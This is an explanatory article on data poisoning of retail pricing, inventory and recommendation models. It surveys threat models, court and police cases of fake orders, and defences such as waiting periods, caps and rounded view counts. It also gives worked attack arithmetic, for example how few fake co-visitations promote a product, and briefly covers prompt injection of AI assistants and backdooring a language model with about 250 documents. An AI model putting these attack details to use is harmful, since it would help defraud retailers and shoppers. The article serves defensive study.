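# Data poisoning defences for pricing, inventory and recommendation models in retail

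## What does poisoning a retail model mean?

Data poisoning means adding false records to a machine-learning model's training data to change the model's later decisions. Retailers are vulnerable to it because much of their data comes from outsiders. Anyone can open an account, click on a product, leave a rating or place an order, and marketplace sellers have an interest in what those records show. A *fake user* is an attacker-controlled account whose clicks, ratings or purchases enter the training data. A *fake order* is a recorded purchase that reflects no real demand, whether the attacker pays for it, claims a refund or cancels it.

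Researchers have studied the problem very unevenly. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) surveys 48 papers on attacks and 46 on defences. Work on pricing consists mostly of theorems about simplified sellers, while inventory research has largely borrowed its defences from other fields and seldom tested them directly. It therefore matters whether a claim that a defence works rests on an experiment, a proof or an analogy.

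### Three decisions and the records behind them

*Thompson Sampling for Dynamic Pricing* (2018), which tested its methods on a working e-commerce site, describes the usual way to set a price. The seller collects the history of an item's prices and the demand at each, fits a statistical model of demand as a function of price, then picks the price that does best under the fitted model. The seller starts without knowing how demand depends on price and has to learn it as sales accumulate. At large scale, people cannot review the resulting prices one by one. Amazon was already making more than 2.5 million price changes a day in 2013, according to *Dynamic Pricing and Learning with Competition* (2018).

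Retailers use past demand to decide how much to order, trying to avoid both lost sales and stock they cannot sell. The traditional approach estimates a probability distribution for demand and then computes the best order from it. *Applying Deep Learning to the Newsvendor Problem* (2016) instead trained a neural network to calculate the order quantity directly from historical data, and *Deep Learning for Perishable Inventory Systems with Human Knowledge* (2026) used networks that also take account of the stock on hand. According to the 2026 paper, a full year of operations may yield only a few hundred observations per item. This scarcity helps an attacker, who could corrupt 5 per cent of the data on a product by falsifying 15 observations out of 300.

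The third decision, which products to show, usually involves *collaborative filtering*, which recommends products based on patterns in what many shoppers clicked, rated or bought. The data can be laid out as a table with a row for every shopper and a column for every product, with almost every cell blank. A common method gives each shopper and each product a short list of numbers and adjusts them during training until shoppers and products with a recorded interaction match well. Shoppers with overlapping purchases end up with similar numbers, and so do products that the same people buy. The model then scores the blank cells and shows each shopper the products with the highest scores. It needs no information about the products themselves, but a kettle's numbers depend on who interacted with it. If fifty fake users buy a slow-selling kettle together with the shop's most popular toaster, training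 makes the two products' numbers more similar, and genuine toaster buyers may start to see the kettle. The survey by Wang and colleagues lists an early version of this trick as the bandwagon attack.

All three decisions also shape the records that the next decision will use. A seller who asks £20 finds out whether that shopper would pay £20, but learns little about £25. A recommender collects clicks only on the products it displayed. A shop that sells out records its sales but not the customers who left without buying. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, regard this loop as the reason learning from a stream of decisions is harder than learning from a fixed data set. (In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options and sees only the result of its choice.) The loop can help an attacker, because false records that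 push a product out of the listings also prevent the genuine clicks that might have corrected the mistake.

### What is and is not poisoning

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines data poisoning as an attack in which the attacker controls a subset of the training data by inserting or modifying it. Some writers use the term more broadly, such as Hershkovitz (2026), whose *Data Poisoning Primer* also includes tampering with ready-made models and with the public sources from which developers draw their data. The narrower meaning fits most shops, where the attacker's natural way in is an ordinary customer or seller account.

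An attacker can also manipulate the inputs to a trained model instead of its training data, which the NIST taxonomy calls evasion. For example, a seller might retouch a product photograph so that an image-based ranking model scores it higher. Restoring the original photograph ends the effect, whereas the effect of poisoned data stays in the model after the attacker has gone. The distinction is less clear for product text. Merchants typically maintain their own titles and descriptions, as *GuardAgent* (2026) notes in its work on recommenders built on language models, and the same text can be an input today and training data next month.

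Hiding instructions for an AI assistant is different from poisoning a retail model. In what Vassilev and colleagues call indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that a language model will read, and the model follows them. Confusingly, this can also be called poisoning. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* reports Microsoft's finding of "AI recommendation poisoning", in which firms put hidden prompts behind AI summary buttons so that an assistant would remember their brand as a trusted source. This changes the assistant's memory but adds nothing to a retailer's training data.

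Ordinary errors, such as a till recording one sale twice, are not poisoning because nobody intends them. A learning algorithm may be unable to distinguish the two. Lykouris and colleagues give the example of a restaurant whose ratings suffer either because competitors post fake reviews or because builders are at work next door, and their method tolerates both without telling them apart. Intent still matters to a defender because an attacker can study the defence and change behaviour to get round it.

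*Drift* is genuine change over time in what shoppers want or how they behave. *Learning to Price* (2026) treats it as part of the pricing task, which it describes as maximising revenue "under uncertain and evolving demand". A jump in umbrella orders may come from rain or from a rival using many accounts, and the shop should restock only in the first case. Retraining on fresh data is the standard response to drift, but it also gives attackers a regular opportunity to poison the model. The NIST taxonomy describes this problem for attack detectors in industrial control systems, which operators retrain on data collected during operation. That evidence is not from retail, but the same opportunity exists wherever a model learns from recent data collected in its own environment.

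### The threat model

A threat model describes what the attacker can do, and a result about a defence means little without one. It should first specify who can change the data. Customers can add clicks, ratings and orders, merchants can edit their own product pages, and an insider with database access could alter anybody's records. Model poisoning, in which attackers change the model's parameters directly, is a stronger attack. Wang and colleagues judge it largely infeasible against a recommender trained on one central server, which leaves false data as the main route.

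An attacker is also limited in how much data they can add, because accounts and purchases cost money and a conspicuous burst of activity invites detection. The attacks in the survey assume widely different amounts, down to a single fake user whose product interactions are carefully chosen.

Studies disagree more about what the attacker knows. A *white-box* attacker has full knowledge of the model and its training data, a *black-box* attacker has little or none, and many studies assume something in between. *GuardAgent* treats the black-box setting as the realistic one, but lets the attacker probe the system using public interactions and product information. *Spattack* (2025) argues that several well-known attacks assume access to the complete interaction history, which is often unrealistic in deployed systems. This is a fair reason to be less alarmed by those attacks, but it doesn't justify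 testing a defence only against attackers with little knowledge, because an attacker can train a substitute model on public data and practise on that. The demanding test is an *adaptive attack*, which is designed with knowledge of the defence in use.

Pricing theory, by contrast, assumes a very powerful attacker. In *Toward Optimal Regret in Robust Pricing* (Kalupahana, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026), the attacker sees the whole history and the seller's probability of choosing each price before deciding whether to falsify a round. *Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* (2026) even allows the false signal to depend on the hidden parameter that the seller is trying to learn. The attacker is limited only in how many rounds it can falsify. A guarantee against this attacker also covers weaker ones within the same simplified market, whereas an experiment with a weak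 attacker doesn't show that a defence would work against a strong one.

The last element is the aim. A *targeted* attack promotes or demotes particular products, and typically the culprit is a vendor. An *untargeted* attack degrades recommendations for everyone, which would suit a competitor of the platform itself. For recommenders, Wang and colleagues write both as one nested optimisation problem. The attacker chooses false records D_M to maximise an attack objective, which is evaluated on parameters Θ*; and Θ* are the parameters the retailer gets by training on the genuine data D and the false data D_M together:

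D_M = arg max L_attack(D, D_M, Θ*), where Θ* = arg min L_rec(D, D_M)

Here L_attack measures the attacker's success and L_rec measures the recommender's training error. Because the two problems are nested, a good attack is laborious to find. The attacker must retrain the recommender for every candidate set of fake records, or retrain a substitute model if they can't access the real one. Most pricing theorems bound the seller's loss regardless of whether the attacker wants the price to be high, low or just wrong.

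The attacker's aim also affects how likely the retailer is to notice the poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues say that attacks on a model's overall performance usually show up in standard accuracy measures, and that targeted poisoning is notoriously hard to defend against. If an attack makes a model recommend one kettle too often, accuracy averaged over the whole catalogue barely changes.

### Measuring the attack and the damage

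The *contamination rate*, written ε, is the share of training records that are false. If 200 of 10,000 recorded orders are fake, ε is 2 per cent. Papers may count accounts instead of records, which can give a very different rate. Suppose 100 of 10,000 accounts are fake, and each leaves 50 clicks where a genuine shopper leaves 10. Then ε is 1 per cent if measured by accounts but nearly 5 per cent if measured by clicks.

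The *corruption budget*, C, is the largest number of rounds in which an attacker can falsify what the learner observes. If a rival can fake the buy-or-leave signal for at most 30 of a season's visitors, C is 30. Kalupahana and colleagues use this definition. Lykouris and colleagues, who introduced the idea for bandits, instead add up the size of the largest alteration in each round. When the signal is either click or no click, this sum is also the number of altered rounds. A retailer will not normally know C in advance, so results that do not require it are more useful in practice.

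A budget of 30 is 3 per cent of 1,000 rounds and a negligible share of a million, but a small ε is not reassuring by itself. According to ITPro, a joint study by the Alan Turing Institute, the AI Security Institute and Anthropic found that about 250 tampered documents could plant a hidden weakness in a language model, regardless of the model's size or how much clean data surrounded them. Sales records may well behave differently.

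*Regret* is the revenue or value lost compared with always making the best fixed decision. In the simplest pricing model every shopper will pay up to the same unknown amount v*, and over T rounds the regret is

R_T = T · v* − (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T)

where r_t is the revenue in round t. Suppose 1,000 shoppers would each pay £20. A seller who charges 200 of them £15 gives up £1,000, one who asks £25 of another 10 loses ten sales worth £200, and if everybody else pays £20 the regret is £1,200. Some regret is unavoidable even among honest shoppers, since the seller has to try prices in order to learn. What a defence can influence is how much more each falsified round adds. The danger is considerable in pricing because, as Kalupahana and colleagues stress, each round reveals a single bit, sale or no sale, and a few wrong bits can send the search for the right price in the wrong direction.

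*Clean accuracy* is how well a model performs for genuine shoppers when there is no attack. If a recommender's lists contain 12 of every 100 products that shoppers later buy, and 11 after the retailer adds a defence, the defence has reduced clean accuracy by one percentage point. *Target exposure* is how often the product an attacker promotes appears in the lists shown to genuine shoppers. If an attack raises the number of shoppers who see a kettle in their lists from 20 in 10,000 to 300 in 10,000, its target exposure rises from 0.2 to 3 per cent. Recommender papers often report this as Hit Ratio@K, where K is the length of the list. It counts appearances whether or not they lead to sales.

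### Where a defence can act

A retailer can intervene at four points. First, it can restrict which records become training data, for instance by accepting ratings only from verified buyers. Second, it can search the records already collected for fake users or fake orders and remove them. This filtering depends on the fakes looking different from the rest, and a patient attacker will imitate real shoppers. Third, it can use a learning method that limits the influence of any one record or gives less weight to suspicious ones. Fourth, after training, it can check the model against a *trusted reference set* (a small body of verified records kept out of reach of outsiders), cap how far a price may move in a day, or go back to an earlier version of the model.

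Other authors group defences differently. Wang and colleagues use two groups, filtering and robust training, and Hershkovitz sorts defences into those before, during and after training. Separating checks at entry from later filtering is useful in a shop because checking a purchase at the till and finding a ring of fake accounts in last month's logs are different jobs, often for different teams. The stages also overlap when a pricing algorithm updates after every sale. That leaves little time to filter anything, so protection depends more on the learning method and on limits to what the algorithm may do.

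A defence must be judged by both the harm it prevents and the accuracy it loses when nobody attacks. Vassilev and colleagues recommend measuring both together, since models built for robustness may be less accurate. In retail, the lost accuracy can easily outweigh the harm prevented. If a shop has a million accounts, 1,000 of them fake, a filter that catches 90 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flags 2 per cent of genuine shoppers will remove 900 fake users and 19,980 real ones. In a month with no attack, it will still remove about 20,000 real users.

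## Who feeds false data to retailers, and what has been documented?

Sellers, rival shops, resellers and a retailer's own trading partners all have reasons to falsify retail records. Courts, police and marketplaces have documented large numbers of fake orders and fake reviews. False records count as data poisoning only if they change what a model has learned. There is much less evidence of that, partly because a false record can distort a decision without any model learning from it. For example, if a marketplace ranks products by units sold, 500 fake orders raise a product's rank immediately.

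The strongest evidence is for documented attacks, which a firm, court, regulator or police force has traced to real culprits. A demonstration by researchers shows that a method can work, but not that anybody uses it for gain. The weakest evidence is for plausible risks, which are supported only by reasoning about how the software works.

### Sellers who buy their own products

Some merchants place fake orders for their own goods, a practice called *brushing*. They do it largely to raise their search rank, since products with higher sales tend to rank higher, as Jin, Yang and Hosanagar (2023) explain in *To Brush or Not to Brush*. Brushing is cheap because the purchase money comes back to the seller, who loses only the hired buyer's fee and any commission. In *E-commerce Reputation Manipulation*, Xu, Liu and colleagues investigated an underground trade that works like a crowdsourcing site,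 where sellers hire people to carry out the fake transactions.

Alibaba, which owns the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Tmall, sued one such broker in 2016. According to Caixin's *Alibaba 'Brushing' Lawsuit Tackles Alleged Online Sales Inflators* (2016), Alibaba accused the broker, a firm with four employees, of creating more than 26 million yuan of false transactions for 3,000 shops over two years. If the allegation is right, the average shop bought less than 9,000 yuan of fake sales, which would be easy to miss among a busy shop's orders. Sixth Tone's *In Judicial First, Man Imprisoned for Fake Taobao Reviews* reports that a court sentenced a man to five years and nine months in prison for fake Taobao transactions and reviews. China IP Magazine describes a Chongqing court case about a company that ran six websites taking orders for false clicks, views and reads, though these were for Tencent's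 services, which are not shops.

Brushing is a documented attack on product ranking in which fake orders inflate a product's sales total. The higher ranking then attracts more genuine buyers, whose purchases enter the training data alongside the fake ones. This later effect is harder to undo, because a marketplace that deletes the fake orders a month later still keeps the genuine sales that followed from them.

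### Rivals who buy in order to harm

Fake orders can also hurt the shop that receives them. Dong Zhichao, whose company checked academic work for plagiarism, hired a student to buy 1,500 items from Paper Pass, his main competitor on Taobao. Dong knew that Taobao looks for sudden surges in sales and wanted it to act against his rival, according to Sixth Tone's *Taobao Seller Sabotages Competition, Receives Jail Sentence*. Taobao lowered Paper Pass's search ranking. The penalty typically lasts a month, but Taobao shortened it to five days after Paper Pass contested it. The loss was nearly 160,000 yuan, according to court documents, and Dong went to jail for a year.

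The orders caused harm by triggering a fraud check, and there is no evidence in the case that a ranking model learned from them. A filter that penalises a product for suspicious orders, instead of just ignoring the orders, gives rivals an easy way to harm that product.

Police in Zhejiang province investigated a larger operation, which the legal newspaper 浙江法治报 described in *差评潮背后的“谜底”* (2024). In April 2023 an umbrella seller received more than 300 orders in a few hours. Refund requests followed the next day, then dozens of bad reviews complaining of rust on an old-fashioned umbrella he did not sell. Two more waves followed over the next two months, and those buyers often requested refunds as soon as he marked the goods as shipped. He counted over 1,600 refunded orders and more than 100 bad reviews across the three waves. According to the newspaper, his monthly turnover fell by 1 million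 yuan and he lost more than 100,000 yuan in profit.

The police traced the money to an e-commerce company in Wenzhou. Its former employees had moved to other shops and taken the top places in several product categories, and the company allegedly tried to push those shops' listings down. It paid hired buyers about 8 yuan an order, so 1,600 orders would have cost roughly 13,000 yuan in fees, far less than the damage. Police believe the group placed more than 10,000 such orders against over 100 merchants. They took criminal measures against 17 people, none of whom had been convicted when the newspaper reported the case.

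The umbrella listing fell from first to second in its category, and the seller cut his price to the minimum to win back genuine buyers and their good reviews. False records affected both the ranking and the price, although a person set the price. Nobody outside the marketplace can tell whether the ranking fell because a formula counts refunds and reviews, because real shoppers stayed away, or because a trained model had learned from the false orders.

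### What the published counts measure

Amazon says it stopped more than 250 million suspected fake reviews in 2023 before they appeared in its shop (Amazon, 2024), and more than 275 million in 2024. For 2025, it says only that it blocked "hundreds of millions", which is too vague to show whether the total rose again.

These figures count blocked reviews. They exclude fake reviews that got through, as well as fake clicks and fake orders, and presumably include honest reviews blocked by mistake. A rise of 25 million could mean more attempts, a better detector or a stricter threshold. Poisoning risk depends on the contamination rate after blocking, which these counts don't measure.

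In 2013, Taobao's security department detected more than 8 million fake buyer accounts with purchases worth over 10 billion yuan, according to Sixth Tone, which cites the state news agency Xinhua. The figure is old, but it shows that a large marketplace can have millions of fake users, far more than most poisoning experiments simulate.

China's market regulator handled 14,200 unfair-competition cases in 2024, of which 5,165 involved online misconduct, according to MLex's *China's SAMR investigates 14,200 unfair-competition cases in 2024, fines $113m* (2025). The online cases cover all kinds of misconduct, and a single case can involve thousands of fake orders, as the umbrella investigation did. The regulator still regards fake traffic as a problem. Its draft guidance of late 2026 would bar rankings based on fabricated transactions and ask ranking publishers to detect fake traffic, according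 to 王 (2026) in *市场监管总局新规征意见*.

### The 2017 experiment on live recommenders

For evidence that false clicks can change what a recommender has learned, the classic source is an experiment on real websites. Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, attacked the lists that shops label "People who viewed this also viewed". Such a list can come from a simple form of collaborative filtering. The site counts how often shoppers view two products in the same session, which is a *co-visitation*, and divides by a measure of how popular the two products are. In the version that Amazon's engineers had published, the similarity of products i and j is

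s_ij = w_ij / √(w_i · w_j)

where w_ij is the number of co-visitations and w_i and w_j are the total views of each product. Each product's page then shows the few others with the highest similarity.

Dividing co-visitations by the square root of the two products' multiplied view counts stops bestsellers from filling every list, but it also makes obscure products easy to promote. Suppose a toaster has 10,000 views, and the last product on its list has 2,500 views and 250 co-visitations with it. That product's similarity to the toaster is 250 / √(2,500 × 10,000), or 0.05. A new kettle with no views needs only 26 fake co-visitations to overtake it, since 26 / √(26 × 10,026) is about 0.051. A site can make this harder by excluding products below a minimum number of views, as YouTube did, because the attacker must then also add fake views of the kettle alone.

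An attacker with a limited number of fake visits must choose which product pages to aim at (the *anchors*) and how many visits to direct to each. Yang and colleagues formulated this choice as a linear optimisation problem that maximises the number of people who see the target product. Demoting a product takes more visits than promoting one, because the attacker has to promote several others until they push it off the anchor's recommendation list. In simulations with 100,000 products, attackers who could see only the public recommendation lists achieved almost a third of the effect achieved by attackers who knew all the co-visitation counts.

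The researchers then tried the method on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn, picking 20 items to promote and 20 to demote on each site. They used one server for about a week to estimate the quantities the sites hid, then for three weeks to open pairs of pages at random intervals. It made about 2,400 to 3,000 fake co-visitations every 12 hours on each site except LinkedIn, for which the paper gives no rate. They disguised the server's address with a commercial service that cost about $10 a month. They faked views rather than purchases because purchases would have been too expensive.

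On YouTube, each promoted video appeared on the lists of more than 200 other videos on average, which together had over 600,000 views. The gains were smaller elsewhere. A promoted restaurant on Yelp appeared on the pages of more than 20 others, and a LinkedIn profile gained about 15 appearances. On eBay, the attack reached fewer anchors than on YouTube and failed on a larger share of those targeted, partly because eBay does not display the number of views and the attacker had to guess it. eBay also gave much more weight to registered users, so the researchers opened ten fake accounts. Amazon showed view-based lists only for products with very few recent sales, and replaced them with purchase-based lists once sales picked up. The researchers dropped the anchors that switched, so their Amazon result applies to slow sellers whose lists stayed stable.

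The demonstration on live shops changed the learned similarities, not just a sales total, although the researchers inferred from page labels that eBay and Amazon used co-visitation counts. They measured appearances on lists, not sales. The experiment is also dated, since YouTube had already introduced a recommender based on deep learning, and the paper leaves open whether the attack would work against it.

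### What researchers have shown since

Later work has studied models that learn from whole purchase histories, and has tried to make attacks work with fewer fake users. In *IndirectAD*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) note that earlier attacks typically needed more than 1 per cent of all accounts to be fake, or over 10,000 on a platform with a million. Their attack works with 0.05 to 0.1 per cent, or 500 to 1,000 accounts on the same platform.

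The saving comes from promoting a product in two steps. The attacker first trains a substitute recommender on public data from the same platform or a similar one to find a *trigger item* that is easy to promote to the intended shoppers. The fake users then interact with both the trigger and the target, much as the bandwagon attack pairs a slow-selling kettle with a popular toaster. The attacker uses adversarial optimisation to adjust the rest of each fake user's history to strengthen the promotion.

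The researchers tested this on three recommenders and four public data sets, two of them from Amazon. In one test on Amazon book data, fake users made up 0.1 per cent of accounts, and the target appeared in the top 20 recommendations for 1.14 per cent of the shoppers it was aimed at. The closest competing attack reached none. When fake users made up 0.05 per cent of accounts, the target reached 0.38 per cent, or 38 shoppers in 10,000. That exposure is modest, but a seller whose product nobody sees might still pay for it.

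Mao and colleagues trained the recommenders on the false data, so the data certainly changed the models. They acknowledge that they did not test the attack against a working platform's registration checks, bot detection or fraud filters. The 2017 experiment did get past the defences of real sites, but those sites ran a simpler recommendation method. Attackers have also used the idea for profit on Taobao, where the "Ride Item's Coattails" attack uses fake clicks to tie an obscure product to a popular one. Attacks on recommendation are better documented than attacks on pricing or inventory, with evidence from both real attacks and demonstrations on trained models.

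### Competitors who show false prices

Many shops run *scrapers*, programs that read prices from competitors' websites. A competitor who recognises a scraper can show it a price that no customer sees. If the shop simply matches the lowest price it finds, a rival selling at £20 can show the scraper £15, and the shop will cut its own price to £15 until someone corrects the feed.

The harm could last longer for a model that learns from the scraped prices. Suppose the shop holds its price at £20 for a month while its scraper records the rival's price as £15, and sales continue as normal because the rival's real price never changed. The records then contain 30 days on which a competitor apparently undercut the shop by £5 and took no customers. A model trained on them will estimate that the competitor's price has little effect on the shop's sales. When the rival actually drops to £15, the model's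 recommended price will still be £20.

Competitors could also pose as shoppers. A fake visitor who looks at a price and leaves adds a record suggesting that the price was too high, and costs almost nothing to produce. Pricing theorems allow for such attackers, but that is not evidence that any exist. Poisoning a pricing model is a plausible risk, but none of the incidents described above reached a pricing algorithm, and the argument that false competitor prices are a threat is based on how the software works.

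### Resellers whose bots hold stock

Resellers use bots to get scarce products before ordinary customers do. If a shop reserves an item as soon as somebody puts it in a basket, the bots can hold stock without paying until the reservation expires. A rival could do the same to make a product look sold out.

Bots that hold stock in baskets can make one retailer order too little and another too much, depending on which records each retailer's demand forecasting model uses. If a shop has 100 games consoles and bots keep 80 of them in baskets all day, genuine shoppers buy the other 20 and anyone who comes later finds none available. A model that learns from completed sales estimates demand at 20 consoles, which may be far too low. A model that counts additions to baskets may estimate several hundred, because the bots add the same consoles again each time a reservation lapses.

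When a reseller only wants the consoles, the false records are a by-product and not data poisoning in the strict sense, but the forecast is equally wrong. The immediate harm is that genuine customers are turned away, which happens whether or not the retailer uses a model. This reasoning makes lasting damage to a trained forecast plausible, but it is weaker evidence than the court and police cases on fake orders.

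### Buyers who inflate orders in a shortage

Suppliers have faced false demand from their own customers for decades. *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) calls this *shortage gaming*. When a product is scarce, a manufacturer often gives each customer the same fraction of what they ordered, so customers can get more by ordering more than they need. Suppose two shops each need 100 printers and the manufacturer has only 100. If both order 100, each gets 50. If one orders 200, it gets 67 and the other gets 33, and the manufacturer records demand for 300 printers when the shops need only 200. Once the shortage ends, customers stop placing the surplus orders or cancel them.

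*Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) argues that a manufacturer will misread demand if it sees only the orders placed with it. When Hewlett-Packard rationed its LaserJet III, orders surged, and managers could not tell real demand from what the paper calls phantom orders. Many resellers cancelled when the rationing ended, and the excess stock and unnecessary capacity cost the company millions of dollars. Motorola's distributors, who had run short of mobile phones at Christmas in 1992 and 1993, ordered far too many at the end of 1994. Motorola announced record quarterly earnings, but its shares fell by almost 10 per cent when investors learned how much unsold stock the dealers had.

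These were business cases, and systematic evidence came two decades later. Bray, Yao and colleagues (2019) present what they call the first hard evidence in *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect*. They studied 1,370 days of data from 73 large stores of a Chinese supermarket chain, all supplied by one warehouse. When stock of an item was in its lowest tenth, the warehouse filled 36 per cent of the stores' orders, against 95 per cent at other times. Store staff could see the warehouse's stock level on the ordering screen, and their bonuses depended partly on not running out. The chance that a store ordered an item on a given day rose from 9.6 to 12.8 per cent when the warehouse ran low. Bray and colleagues estimate that these rushes to order made their measures of the *bullwhip effect*, the tendency of orders to swing more than sales, 6 to 19 per cent larger.

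The supermarket staff, however, were hoarding rather than lying. The stores wanted every box they asked for, and exaggerating brought no advantage because the warehouse filled orders in the sequence it received them. The buyers in the 1997 account, by contrast, ask for goods they don't want. The two behaviours look the same in the order records, and either would lead a forecasting model to overestimate what shoppers are about to buy.

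Inflated orders are a documented cause of bad stock decisions, but in the printer and telephone cases people made those decisions. Damage to a trained inventory model remains a plausible risk, and the supermarket's software shows one way it could happen. Every morning the software recommended an order quantity for each product, using ten inputs including average sales over the previous 35 days, and staff changed only about a tenth of the recommendations. Fake purchases by customers would enter that average, though inflated orders from stores would not. If the umbrella seller had used the same average, the first 300 fake orders alone would have raised his apparent sales by almost nine umbrellas a day for five weeks, unless the system subtracted the refunds.

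## Which records should be allowed into the training data?

If the forecast had left out refunded orders, it would have left out the 300 fake umbrella orders, and nobody would have had to work out who placed them. By controlling what enters the training data, a retailer can make each counted record expensive to produce, without having to recognise fakes. But a rule that keeps out fake orders also keeps out some real ones.

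### Purchases that shoppers keep

The simplest rule is to train on purchases and ignore clicks. This would have stopped the 2017 experiment on live shops, which relied on fake page views. But if 3 visits in 100 end in a purchase, the rule discards the other 97, and a new product may have almost no records. A less wasteful rule also includes clicks, but only from accounts that have bought something and kept it, so an attacker needs one real purchase per account.

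Leaving returned purchases out of the training data stops an attacker from inflating demand for a kettle by buying 500 and sending them all back. In clothing, though, a shopper who returns a coat because it is too small still wanted it. A recommender can reasonably treat that order as a sign of interest, while a stock model should subtract it because the coat goes back on the shelf. The retailer must also decide whether returns count against a product. The group that police investigated in Zhejiang allegedly used refunds to do damage, and removing refunded orders from a sales total does not prevent this if the model also treats a high refund rate as evidence of poor quality.

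A model retrained every night will learn from a fake order before the buyer cancels it and gets a refund. With a waiting period, the shop holds each order back for, say, 30 days and adds it to the training data only if the buyer has kept the goods. Deleting refunded orders later is a weaker defence, because any genuine sales they attracted stay in the data.

*AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and other agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, supports waiting periods by analogy with Wikipedia. Wikipedia publishes copies of its pages at known times, so an attacker can make false edits just before a copy is made and get them into training data before editors notice. The guidance cites an analysis in which attackers could poison up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia this way. It recommends copying pages in random order, freezing edits long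 enough for review, and any other reasonable method that lengthens the time an attacker must control the data. A shop that retrains its models every Sunday has the same weakness, because attackers can place orders on Saturday and cancel them on Monday.

The delay hurts most when demand changes quickly. With a 30-day wait, the training data for a model trained on 1 July includes no orders placed after 1 June, and the shop could sell out of fans in a heatwave before its forecast rose. A stock model may therefore need a shorter wait than a recommender, perhaps with a limit on how far unconfirmed orders can raise the forecast.

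### The price of 500 counted purchases

Suppose a promoter wants a shop to count 500 purchases of a $20 item. If the shop gives a click the same weight as a purchase, the promoter can use automated visits instead of buying anything. At the rate Yang and Gong sustained on most sites, 500 visits would take at most two and a half hours, and the only fee would be about $10 for a month's use of a service that disguises the visits.

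If orders count immediately, this example assumes that hired buyers charge $1 each, close to the 8 yuan that buyers received in the Zhejiang case, and cancel before dispatch for a full refund. If orders count only after being kept for 30 days, the cost depends on who receives the $20 sale price. The example also assumes that a marketplace seller promoting its own item spends $3 to send a nearly empty parcel and loses $2 in commission, but recovers the rest of the sale price. An outsider who doesn't receive the sale price loses the full $20.

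| What the shop counts | Cost to the item's seller | Cost to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | $10 | $10 |
| Orders, at once | $500 | $500 |
| Orders kept for 30 days | $3,000 | $10,500 |

The waiting period makes the attack 21 times more expensive for an outsider but only six times more expensive for the seller, who is the more likely attacker. If each extra genuine sale brings $5 of profit, the seller recovers the $3,000 after 600 sales. That expense would deter a seller promoting an obscure kettle, but probably not one competing for first place in a popular category.

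The outsider's cost could also be lower than this figure. Reselling the goods at half price would cut it to $5,500. A criminal using stolen cards would not pay the $20, and the cardholder might not dispute the charge until after the 30 days are up.

### Caps and trust weights

A cap limits how much one account, device or payment card can add to the training data. If a shop counts at most two purchases of a product per account each month, an account that buys 500 kettles in a month adds only two, and an attacker would need 250 accounts to get all 500 counted. Applying the cap jointly to accounts that share a card or device makes those 250 harder to run from one office. The cap does little against hired buyers, who use their own accounts, phones and cards.

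Caps also undercount purchases by businesses and by families who share a tablet. A hotel's order for 40 kettles is probably little more useful to a recommender than an order for one, so a cap does the recommender little harm. The stock model has to count all 40, because they all left the warehouse. If a retailer applies the same cap to both models, it protects the recommender but makes the stock model undercount sales.

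Yang and Gong proposed a cap on how many co-visitations a registered user can add to each pair of products. They also suggested showing a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs, to visitors who request too many pages from one internet address. The threshold could be ten pages in five minutes if most genuine visitors open about that many. Attackers can solve the puzzles with software or pay people to do it, but both methods slow them down. Yang and Gong did not test these two measures, and their own attack switched between more than 100 servers around the world, which would have weakened any limit per address.

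Trust weights are more flexible than caps. The shop might count a purchase from a new account as 0.1 and one from an account with a year of orders that weren't returned as 1. An attacker using new accounts would then need 5,000 purchases to add 500 to a product's weighted count. The rule also discounts genuine new customers, so a shop expanding into a new city would keep recommending what its existing customers like. Attackers can get around the rule by letting accounts age or by taking over old ones. The shop can also base the weights on statistical signs that an account is fake, which lets it discount a suspicious record without deleting it.

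### Why rounded view counts help

Exact public view counts make it much easier for Yang and Gong's attacker to work out how many fake visits will put a product on another product's recommendation list. The researchers proposed showing ranges instead, and in their slides a video with 3,827 views appears as "3500+" in steps of 500, or "2000+" in steps of 2,000. An attacker who guesses too low wastes the visits because the product never reaches the list, while one who guesses too high uses up visits that could have gone to another list.

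In simulation, showing view counts in ranges of 2,000 cut the attack's effect by about 40 per cent, and an attacker who could see the ranges did about as well as one who saw no counts. The simulated products had between 100 and 20,000 views, with far more at the low end, and by a rough calculation about 95 per cent of them would have shared the lowest range. A shop with much busier pages would therefore need wider ranges.

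Rounding removes no training data, because the shop keeps the exact numbers for its own models, but shoppers lose some information about what is popular. Most of the attack's effect remained after rounding, even though the simulated attacker only picked a random number within each range. A real attacker can learn by trial and error, as the researchers did on the live sites, where they checked the lists every 12 hours and replaced the product pages on which the attack kept failing.

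### Noise added on shoppers' devices

Under *local differential privacy*, each person's device randomly alters an answer before sending it. The company collecting the answers can't be sure any single one is true, but it can estimate totals because it knows how often devices alter them. A retailer could use this to count bestsellers without learning what any individual bought. *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy for Ranking Estimation* (Zhan, Tang and colleagues, 2025) studies how fake users exploit the method.

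In the simplest version, a device reports the shopper's true product with probability p and each other product with a smaller probability q. If n devices report and m of them name the kettle, the estimated number of kettle buyers is

(m − nq) / (p − q)

Subtracting nq removes the reports that would name the kettle by chance. Dividing by p − q scales up the remainder to account for kettle buyers whose devices named something else. A fake user skips the random step and always names the kettle, which adds (1 − q) / (p − q) to the estimate, while a genuine kettle buyer adds 1 on average.

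The two probabilities depend on the number of products, d, and on a privacy setting b, where a lower b means more noise:

p = e^b / (e^b + d − 1), q = 1 / (e^b + d − 1)

With ten products and b = 1, p is about 0.23 and q about 0.09, so one fake user counts as much as six genuine buyers. Without the noise, one fake user would count as one buyer. Halving b protects shoppers better but raises the figure from six to about 15.

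For larger catalogues, a device can send a row of ones and zeros, one per product, after flipping some at random. With 100 products and b = 1, a genuine row contains about 27 ones. A fake user can therefore mark 27 chosen products without sending an unusual number of ones, and add about 3.2 buyers to each chosen product's count.

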